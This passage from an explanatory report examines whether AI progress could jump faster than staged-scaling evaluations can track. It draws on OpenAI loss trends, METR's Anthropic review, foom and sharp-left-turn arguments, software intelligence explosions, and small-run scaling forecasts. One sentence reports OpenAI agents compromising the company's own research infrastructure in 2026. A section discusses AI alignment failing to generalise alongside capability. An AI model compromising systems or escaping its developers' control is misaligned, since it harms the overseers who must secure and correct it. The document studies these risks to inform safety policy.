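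The next break appeared in the pretraining loss, which OpenAI published in November 2026 for 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain of METR fitted trend lines to all but the last model, which is unreleased, and found that the loss fell 7.1 times as fast after February 2026 as before (0.156 a year instead of 0.022). The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR now gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

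At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.117 in the nine months from February to November, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Under the 2020 scaling law from Kaplan's team, the same fall from a starting loss of about 0.9 would require roughly 16 times more training compute. That law describes web text and an older network design, so this estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

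METR found no break in capability scores at the same time as the break in loss, either in the ECI or in its own capability index, the MCI. Epoch AI's published scores are consistent with this. The highest ECI score was 154 in November 2025, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Models*. The two figures come from different releases of the ECI and are only roughly comparable, but they imply a gain of about 15 points a year, the same rate as since 2024.

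Three METR researchers have suggested a reason for the mismatch, in a note that had less review than METR's full reports. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of output tokens. The ECI and the MCI don't limit how much a model writes, so better use of tokens can raise its score with little change in its loss. OpenAI's progress would then have come largely from better use of tokens before 2026 and more from pretraining in 2026, though its overall pace could have been steady. The hypothesis fits the change from GPT-4o to o3, when the score rose sharply at almost the same loss.

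### Why the loss fell faster

The first explanation to consider is the measurement artefact that Ord suspects. Its best-known possible source is the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o's loss looks too high next to GPT-4's, and the early trend looks too flat. That would exaggerate the ratio of seven, but it would not explain why the loss dropped in 2026, two years after the change.

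The loss figures Kaplan published for Anthropic are a partial check, because they come from different text. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling, while OpenAI's had been nearly flat. So pretraining probably improved at both companies, and OpenAI's flat period needs explaining as much as the drop that followed.

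Larger runs and better algorithms both lower the loss, and a loss curve alone doesn't show how much each contributed. AI could have helped with either, by finding better methods or by fixing the faults that stop large runs. But the timing makes AI help less likely to be the main cause of the bend. A model that appeared in early 2026 took months to design and train, so most of the work behind it was done in 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

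In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offered an explanation that needs no acceleration in research. It starts from the widely held view that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. About five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, enough time for another of the largest training runs, which outsiders estimate take three to four months. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used a compute overhang in one or more larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

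The sizes are plausible. Efficiency gains of 3× a year, a rate near the middle of published estimates, would give 9× over two years. OpenAI would then have needed less than twice the compute to reach the 16× suggested by the old scaling law. Mowshowitz's reading of the loss figures also helps gw's case. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a much older and unusually large model, so the first part of the 2026 fall in loss only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached through model size.

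This seems the best explanation of the bend, though AI help may well have become more important during 2026. If OpenAI was using up a stock of methods and chips, its models' loss should fall more slowly in 2027. If AI systems now do much of the research, the loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster.

### Anthropic's late-2025 break

Anthropic's measured capability progress sped up a few months before the trend in OpenAI's loss changed. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR used the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff to examine how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It had access to internal benchmark and training data and interviewed employees. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's AECI score. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as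 before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI might account for about 80% of the current acceleration. It had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. In informal polls, some employees put the speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR gave these estimates little weight because people had answered without much thought. AI systems had also not yet carried out any major, high-impact model-training task on their own. METR was more confident that Anthropic's training compute had not grown faster than before and so could not explain the acceleration.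 Other causes unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could decline requests and redact anything it wanted to keep private, and METR reported that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing parts include details of the causes unrelated to AI and, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. The 80% figure is therefore a well-informed reviewer's opinion, which the published data alone do not establish. METR also warned that models may have become overfitted to the benchmarks, and that the acceleration may look large because Anthropic had been progressing rather slowly before.

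Whether the AECI shows a jump or a steeper slope depends on which models one includes. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model larger than its Opus series, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal models rule that out, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope about 1.6 times the earlier one also fits well. On this view, progress may have reached double the earlier rate only recently, after running at around 1.5 times that rate for much of 2026. dprkay also points out that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise, and that benchmark makers respond to the latest models, which might make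 the trend in any index of this kind closer to a straight line.

Anthropic's public ECI scores look more like a jump than the AECI does. Its best score rose 13 points in six and a half months, from 150 in November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) to 163 in June 2026, then only one point in the next three months, to 164 in September. This is weak evidence because there are so few models and the intervals are so wide, but it is a reason not to treat the doubled slope as settled.

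The writer nostalgebraist raises a different objection, about the cause of the acceleration. An entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that began that year, was written after METR's review and splits the ECI by company. It shows that the industry's 2024 break was a break for OpenAI, whose faster progress put it in the lead, so that for a while its trend was the industry's trend. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Anthropic then caught up, since it had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either break. Each company therefore accelerated once, rather than the whole industry accelerating twice, to four times its original rate. Since nobody credited AI coding agents with the first break, nostalgebraist suggests that the second may also be the effect of large-scale RL for reasoning, which arrived later at Anthropic.

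This explanation fits METR's finding that something other than AI contributed in late 2025, and it explains why the best ECI score of any company kept climbing at about 15 points a year. But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation works only if the company made a large increase in RL several months later. The evidence that could confirm this is either unpublished or blacked out. METR had seen that evidence and still gave most of the credit to AI, so its judgment deserves some weight.

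If AI help did not cause the acceleration, it still needs an explanation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observes that if AI did not add much research effort, the same effort must now produce more progress than it used to, unless hiring or compute for experiments also grew faster. Faster hiring is plausible, since dprkay counted two people who brought it up among the eleven whom METR quoted. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other put it in the top two.

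Under staged scaling, the right evaluation schedule depends on what caused the break in Anthropic's trend. If RL caused it, progress should continue at roughly the new rate, and the company can set a new schedule to match. If AI help caused it, progress should speed up again as the models improve, and any fixed schedule will become too slow.

### The jumps in months of trend

For each of the largest gains on the ECI, the table shows how far ahead of the trend the new model was, measured in time. This is the time the gain would have taken at the trend rate minus the time it actually took, calculated for both the older rate of 8 points a year and the newer rate of 15.

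| Gain | ECI points | Time taken | Ahead of older trend | Ahead of newer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 14 | 7 months | 14 months | 4 months |
| Best earlier model of any company (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to o1 | 10 | 7 months | 8 months | 1 month |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 18 | 11 months | 17 months | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Anthropic's best model of June 2026 | 13 | 6.5 months | – | 4 months |

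In December 2024, people knew only the older trend. By that trend, the first full reasoning model was a little over a year ahead of expectations for OpenAI and about eight months ahead for the industry as a whole, because Google's best model had already been ahead of GPT-4o. The scores of older models are especially uncertain. GPT-4o's interval runs from 118 to 131, which could change its row in the table by many months. On Anthropic's version of the index, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 was 22 points instead of 18, which would have put o3 about 22 months ahead of the older trend. Measured against the newer trend, none of the gains in the table is worth more than about four months.

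The loss figures show a far larger jump. The fall in OpenAI's loss between February and November 2026 put the company about four and a half years ahead of its own earlier trend, yet the ECI showed almost nothing unusual. A company that planned its steps by loss would have seen no jump in 2024 and the largest on record in 2026, the reverse of what it would have seen using the ECI.

These gains are also larger than the steps a company sees between versions during development. OpenAI released o1-preview between GPT-4o and o1, and its score of 135 was about halfway between theirs. METR's graph of Anthropic's models includes two internal ones that dprkay takes to be versions of public models at a different stage of training. Their scores differ from those of the public versions by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent rate of 29 points a year.

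## Arguments that a future jump could be much larger

The first reasoning models moved OpenAI ahead by less than two years of progress at the trend of the time. Some researchers expect a future jump to be far larger, for reasons that developments since 2024 provide little evidence for or against. Someone might find a kind of algorithm that needs very little compute. A model's abilities might suddenly extend to new domains while its alignment does not. Or AI systems might make many discoveries between one evaluation and the next.

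### A new algorithm on existing hardware

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, defends in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) a scenario that people worried about AI often discussed ten or twenty years ago. In this scenario, a small team builds a system that goes very quickly from unimpressive to far beyond human ability ("foom"), with very little compute. His argument rests on the following premises.

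1. The human brain learns with a fairly simple algorithm that nobody has worked out yet and that large language models do not use.
2. A computer running this algorithm would need much less compute than AI companies already own.
3. Once some version of it does anything impressive, very little research separates it from superintelligence. Byrnes guesses somewhere between zero and 30 person-years.

If all three are true, whoever finds the algorithm could pass the dangerous level within one project, without a series of weaker models to learn from.

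If an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person exists and can spread its learning over many chips, the hardware for it is already available. In a 2020 report, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second are probably enough to match the human brain, within a plausible range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. At that rate, matching a brain's first 30 years, or about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, would take roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is 1% of a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and 10,000 H100 chips at full speed could perform it in little more than a day. Even the top of Carlsmith's range gives only 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This count leaves out what evolution contributed, but the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, which is enough for a compact design but far too little for a large body of knowledge.

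One objection is that if such an algorithm existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that a very profitable technology seldom has to wait years for a breakthrough that people could have made much earlier. He offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, but neither is a close parallel because neither had thousands of well-paid researchers looking for it. However, most of today's AI researchers work on improving language models, so a very different approach gets only a small part of their effort.

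The weakest premise is that little research would remain. Magic, the closest example of a small team with little compute, needed tens of changes before it could use about half of GPT-3's pretraining compute to match a leading open model. A second run, costing about $4 million, did better on held-out text than every open base model. Magic estimates that the same result would have cost more than $100 million with DeepSeek's recipe, but companies with closed models had already reached that level.

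Byrnes argues that a language model is useful early because it learns its abilities from human text. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so its early versions would seem weak beside existing products. By the time one could compete with a language model, it would already have the general ability to learn and invent, and more of that ability would take it past human level. The argument is coherent, but no working system exists to test it on. Such a jump would be a problem for staged scaling because the training run might fall below every compute threshold in law or company policy, and the team might have no evaluation programme.

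### Capability that generalises while alignment does not

A jump could also make earlier safety work useless. Soares named this possibility the "sharp left turn" in 2022. He expects AI systems to start working very well at some point in domains far from their training, including those that let humans, but not chimpanzees, reshape the world. He also expects that their alignment will not extend to those domains, and that the change will break many properties developers had relied on.

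The main argument is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants. The resulting abilities were general enough for physics and space travel, but the "goal" of leaving descendants did not carry over in the same way, since people use contraception. Soares thinks this asymmetry arises because skills such as planning and finding causes work in almost every domain, and practical failures expose mistakes in them. He sees no comparable correction for a system whose aims differ from those its developers intended.

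Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that the human jump in capability had causes specific to evolution, which AI training does not share. Genes change over generations, while a brain learns from moment to moment. For most of the history of life, nearly everything an animal learnt died with it. Once humans began to pass on knowledge through culture, it could accumulate within centuries. AI training has no comparable loss to fix, because it writes what the model learns directly into the parameters, and the model starts from the written record of human culture. Pope does not rule out fast progress from other causes, such as AI systems that do AI research.

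Beren Millidge of Zyphra has argued that alignment is likely to generalise further than capabilities. In this view, a system that robustly wants to help can apply that motive in an unfamiliar situation before it can act competently there. Judging whether an outcome is good is also usually easier than bringing it about.

In his review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI. Its alignment can keep up with what it learns if people keep checking and correcting it, but if it learns on its own for a long time, it will come up with ideas and options that nobody had in mind during training. He also objects that the optimistic argument assumes an AI that is already robustly motivated to obey or help, and he questions whether developers will have achieved that. He is mostly pessimistic,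 though he suggests some approaches that might work.

Language models have not yet made such a turn. DeepSeek-R1's gains, for example, hardly extended to the software tasks on which it had done little RL. Companies have also survived the alignment failures seen so far. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and it paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it tightened security, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Barak expects early, visible failures like this one. The incident doesn't refute Soares, because his prediction concerns systems that learn and act well outside their training for long periods. Companies are building towards such systems, but the evidence so far comes mostly from systems that don't yet do this and are easier to align.

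### Many breakthroughs between two evaluations

The argument that gets the most attention in 2026 starts with AI systems taking over AI research. The better methods they find make the research cheaper or better, which leads to more methods. If each round of discoveries more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the next, progress accelerates even if nobody adds more chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. It doesn't require an unknown algorithm or a sudden generalisation.

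Whether it happens depends on a parameter called r, which Davidson describes as a measure of how steep the diminishing returns to research are. The usual estimate is

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

A simple model explains why 1 is the threshold. Let S be the efficiency of the software and E the research effort. Suppose that S grows at a rate proportional to E<sup>λ</sup> / S<sup>β</sup>, where λ says how much extra effort helps and β says how quickly discoveries get harder. While effort grows steadily, S settles into growing λ/β times as fast as E, and that ratio is r. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so E rises in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to

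S<sup>λ − β</sup> = S<sup>β(r − 1)</sup>

When r is above 1, the exponent is positive and each improvement speeds up the next. Progress continues when r is below 1, but it slows down. The table shows how software efficiency grows after full automation, assuming that β is 1 and the first doubling takes three months.

| Months after automation | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2× | 2× | 2× |
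| 6 | 3.3× | 4× | 5.8× |
| 9 | 5.0× | 8× | 68× |
| 12 | 7.1× | 16× | no limit in the model |

Physical limits would eventually stop the growth in the last column. Until then, a developer that evaluates its models at every fourfold gain would have about five months for the first step, eleven weeks for the second, under six weeks for the third, and under three for the fourth. Evaluations at fixed intervals would soon be too infrequent, even though the curve has no break.

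The value of r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research inputs, is poorly known. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains run from about 1.9× to about 10×. If, as an illustration, research inputs had doubled every year, r would be between 0.9 and 3.3. If they had quadrupled every year because the compute for experiments also grew quickly, r would be between 0.5 and 1.7. Both ranges include the threshold of 1.

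Scale-dependent methods inflate estimates of r, because part of their measured gain comes from larger training runs, whereas the number of chips stays fixed in a software explosion. The two ways of calculating a company's gain described earlier gave a little over 3× and 2.5× for the same year. The logarithm of the lower figure is about a quarter smaller, so an r of 1.2 estimated from the higher figure would drop to about 0.9, which is too low to sustain the predicted explosion.

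The effect is small if, as Davidson guesses, companies measure their progress every few months. If compute grows by perhaps a third between measurements, the exaggeration in his example would shrink from about a third to about 7%, assuming the year's discoveries all depend equally on scale. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

Josephson thinks the compute needed to recognise a good idea is a bigger obstacle. He roughly estimates that about 99% of past efficiency gains came from methods that help only at large scale. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, looked unremarkable in 2019 because researchers tried it mostly on small models, where memory wasn't a constraint. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could miss such ideas or lack the compute to confirm them. Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small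 experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford frontier training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s.

His evidence covers only pretraining, and his team's experiments used a model of about 165 million parameters. Post-training experiments often use smaller models, and many more of them, so compute may restrict them less. About half of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more compute than GPT-2 did, which also suggests that compute restricts research less than his evidence implies. Compute will probably slow the loop without stopping it. The slowdown could keep r below 1, but nobody has measured it precisely enough to say.

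### The case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the standard reply to all such scenarios in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. The mediocre version will be worth a lot of money, so people will build it as soon as they can and put it to work. By the time the powerful version arrives, the mediocre one will have changed the economy, and the last step will start from a much higher level. He made this testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

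He also answers the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for technology, so their lack of it is weak evidence about what a slightly smaller brain could do if someone had bred it for that purpose. AI developers do train for useful abilities at every stage, so a system with slightly less of some general talent should be slightly less useful rather than useless.

AI Impacts searched the records of past technologies for sudden advances and found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. They include the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858, which carried a message across an ocean that ships took days to cross, the first nuclear weapons in 1945, and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures. The researchers looked for likely cases, so their list exaggerates how common such jumps are.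 Several also involve measures of little importance, such as the size of the largest ship. Large discontinuities are rare, but the atomic bomb shows that they can happen in important technologies.

The bomb also shows that gradual progress inside a laboratory warns only the people who can see it. The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, initially produced about half a watt, less than three years before the first nuclear explosion. The reactor was Christiano's mediocre version, and the project's scientists learnt from it. Because the project was secret, almost everyone else learnt of the technology from the bombing of Hiroshima.

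Another argument for gradual progress is that most gains consist of many small parts, which are much less likely to arrive all at once than a single large improvement. Amodei's account of frequent multipliers around 1.2× and very rare ones around 10× fits this. So does the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Its contestants have made training about 31 times faster over dozens of records, mostly through fairly shallow changes. One contestant got a 30% speed-up essentially by switching to a newly released software library. The largest contribution that Patel and Han measured came from six years of improvements to training data, made by many teams that found new ways to scrape, extract and filter text.

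This reply is weakest against Byrnes's scenario. Byrnes could accept that a crude version will come first and still deny that anyone will notice it, because language models will do everything it does, and do it better. Nobody would have a commercial reason to develop it until it was nearly finished. Christiano's argument assumes that the crude version is valuable, so it is much weaker where that is false. The argument is stronger against the software explosion, because companies already sell AI research assistants and report on what they can do.

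### Gradual over years, sudden within weeks

Even if Christiano is right about the economy, staged scaling may not be safe, because his forecast is about years, while an evaluation or a decision about whether to continue takes weeks. A capability that grows smoothly from useless to superhuman over 18 months would easily pass his test, but a company that releases a major model every six months would see it in three steps.

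Even if each algorithmic improvement is small, the total jump could be large if AI finds improvements quickly. Suppose human researchers find one 1.2× improvement a month. Over a six-week evaluation period, the company gains about 1.3×. If AI systems instead find ten such improvements a month, and their effects multiply fully, the 15 found in those six weeks produce a gain of about 15×. The evaluators would then face a model nearly two fourfold steps beyond the one they tested.

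A model's abilities can also change abruptly while one measure of its progress improves smoothly. When OpenAI published its loss figures, Yudkowsky wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A developer might forecast the next model's loss precisely and still not know whether the model will have a particular capability, such as being able to break into a bank.

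For staged scaling, whether gradualists or their opponents are right matters less than how many evaluation steps fit into the time AI takes to go from a harmless research assistant to a dangerous one. That number depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research.

### How fast AI was improving AI by late 2026

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In mid-August, its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for each workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked less in total than humans. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports from a second OpenAI study that the average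 was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher by October.

Success rates are more informative than hours of running time, which are a poor measure of results. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the increase may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. Success rates also vary widely by type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

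People still decide the direction of research. In the September data, very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers interviewed for the later study complained about the agents' judgement. They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is accurate, AI had begun to contribute to the kind of discovery that enlarges a scaling step.

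OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably not keep pace with these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, research would go only five times faster. Compute is also a bottleneck, because chips are in short supply. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the chips allocated to RL on them fell by 59% in a week, and researchers' other RL work quickly took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

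Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt, the report said that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one Gemini 4 model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. But at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

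The two companies' reports conflict less than they appear to, because OpenAI mostly measured research inputs while Google DeepMind looked at outputs. If agents multiply research effort several times over and capability still rises at its old rate, then either their work adds much less than the hours worked would imply, or r is low, or the results have not yet reached a finished model. In the last case, the effect would appear in 2027. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did find faster progress at Anthropic, but the cause remains in dispute.

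Pachocki expects the effect to become much larger soon. OpenAI's model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he thinks a similar series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Lorica adds that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to those discoveries. Pachocki has a commercial interest in the abilities of OpenAI's models, but his forecast led him in September to call on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and to ask for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

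The mathematical results are an example of many discoveries arriving together, since OpenAI released them in one batch. They also needed a lot of checking. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Checking is easier in mathematics than in pretraining, because a computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, whereas the only way to be sure that a training method works at full size is to train a large model with it. If many ideas for pretraining arrived together, they would all have to pass that test, and the supply of chips limits how many can be tested at once.

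Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI would get there about five or six months after the model that reached 0.76. At the rate of previous years, it would have taken about three years.

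## Testing an innovation in small runs first

An efficiency gain is much easier to manage if the developer knows about it before the large run begins. Developers usually do, because they test new methods on small models before risking an expensive large run. The experiments a company uses to decide whether to adopt a method also let it estimate how far the next model's capabilities will jump. This is the strongest reason to expect that staged scaling can cope with better algorithms. However, small runs predict pretraining loss much better than they predict particular abilities, and they are little help in predicting what later training will add.

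### From small runs to a large one

A developer with a new method and a planned run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP might proceed as follows.

1. It trains a series of models with the new method, for example at 10<sup>20</sup>, 10<sup>21</sup>, 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and a matching series with the old method.
2. At each size, it tries many combinations of hyperparameters and keeps the best result. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters.
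3. It fits a curve to each series, usually L(C) = aC<sup>−b</sup> + c, where c is the loss that no amount of compute removes.
4. From the two curves, it calculates the efficiency multiplier at each size, checks whether the multiplier is growing, and extends the trend to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.
5. It trains one larger model, say at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, that it left out of the fit, and compares the loss with the prediction.

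Testing an innovation in small runs takes little more than 1% of the planned run's compute, not counting the search for good hyperparameters. This method can predict loss very well. For example, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used about a ten-thousandth of its compute.

According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, small experiments most often go wrong in the search for hyperparameters. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are unusually sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134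 million. At those rates, a random search needs about 36 tries for a 95% chance of finding a good combination for the smaller model and about 9 for the larger one. Small models also need less compute per try. Trying 256 combinations at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP each would use 0.03% of the compute of the planned run, whereas trying them at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP each would use a quarter of it.

Poor tuning matters for safety because a small error in loss becomes a large error in the multiplier. Under the 2020 scaling law from Kaplan's team, a loss that is 1% too high makes a method look about 1.2 times less efficient than it is, and one that is 5% too high makes it look 2.7 times less efficient. If researchers have spent years tuning the old method and only weeks tuning the new one, the comparison will understate the gain, and the company may approve too large a run.

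Lourie and colleagues found that extrapolation compounds small errors even with careful tuning. They recommend small runs mainly for learning which of two designs improves more with scale. In *Predictable Scaling*, Zhong (2026) correctly ranked proposed changes to recommendation models using small runs that took 12–21% of the compute of full-scale tests. That is a much larger share than a typical small run for a frontier language model uses. A ranking is also not enough for staged scaling, because the developer needs to know how large the gain is.

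*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to data from 485 published models. Other things being equal, models close in size to the target model gave the best predictions. Including losses from partway through each run made predictions much more accurate. Because results vary randomly from run to run, several small models were sometimes more useful than a single large one.

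Some teams don't try to extrapolate benchmark scores. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a newly formed team that trained a language model with 30 billion parameters on 11.8 trillion tokens, after two pilot runs that it stopped at 1 trillion and 3 trillion. The network settings, data and infrastructure all changed together, and the team judged that a small-model study able to settle questions about such changes would cost as much as the full run. It therefore used the pilots to find faults. In the main run, however, work became badly unbalanced between the sub-networks in one layer, mostly between 2.2 and 6 trillion tokens, a stage the first pilot never reached. Small runs can also fail to show a method's benefits, since some methods help only large models.

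Loss is also an awkward measure for some innovations. Larsen and colleagues mention companies that change their tokenizer or train a model to predict several tokens at once. The old and new losses may then not be comparable, so the developer has to compare abilities instead.

### From loss to abilities

A benchmark score can move erratically while the loss falls smoothly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found one cause of this in multiple-choice tests (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). Using five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and twelve benchmarks, they measured how closely the models' results on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions.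 When the team compared the correct answer only with the other answers on offer, the share fell to about 40%. It fell further when they counted only whether the model chose correctly.

A model's choice of answer is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 4% and the most tempting wrong answer 3%, while a larger model gives them 8% and 9%. The larger model doubles the probability of the correct answer, in line with the trend, but gets the question wrong.

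The models Schaeffer's team studied are small by today's standards, and an average score over many questions is steadier than the score on a single question. But a similar problem can arise whenever a test scores gradual improvement as pass or fail, as many tests of dangerous abilities do. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

They also cite more encouraging evidence that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same abilities, even if their architectures differ. A more efficient architecture should then produce roughly the abilities that a much larger model with the old architecture would have had. If nobody has trained that larger model, the developer still doesn't know what those abilities are, but it doesn't have to worry that the new architecture itself will add strange new ones. The developer can't assume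 the same of a new dataset, because the relation holds only for fixed data. This is a serious gap, since Patel and Han found that better data had contributed more than better model designs at the sizes they tested.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of predicting abilities without using loss, on 38 models. Two methods predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date, and four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. The team fitted each method to the models released earlier and predicted the scores of the best later ones. The most accurate method started from the release date and had a typical error of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 12 for predicting scores directly from compute.

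The team then used a similar method to forecast results on SWE-Bench Verified, a test in which AI agents solve software problems. It predicted that by January 2026 agents would solve 54% of the problems with a simple set of tools and 87% with the best tools and prompts. The forecasts differ so much because results depend heavily on the software around a model. With the team's simple tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems, while the best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%. To predict what its next model will do in the world, a developer therefore also has to predict what other people will build around it.

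Release date predicts scores well because it stands in for everything that usually improves over time, including algorithms. Forecasts based on it therefore can't predict when an algorithm will be much better than usual. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged that their forecast left out the longer reasoning introduced with o1 and might be too low. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extended its time-horizon trend six months ahead and judged that further development would pose a low risk if trends held, but it could not rule out that an algorithmic breakthrough would break the trend.

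### What later training will add

Small pretraining runs don't include the stage that gave the first reasoning models most of their gains. To make up for this, a developer can try to predict from a pretrained model how good the finished model will be.

Zhang and colleagues used about 7,000 models and six benchmarks to estimate a ceiling on scores after post-training, defined as the score that only the top 2% of models exceeded at each amount of pretraining compute. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the ceiling was 54% on a hard mathematics test and 83% on an instruction-following test. They then fitted the ceiling to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the benchmarks, the share of new models below the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The mathematics ceiling kept rising, and the instruction-following ceiling was also less stable.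 Pretrained models start far below the ceiling on both of these tests, so the predictions were weakest where post-training adds most. A new kind of training could raise the ceiling on any test, and the method would detect this only after models trained that way appeared.

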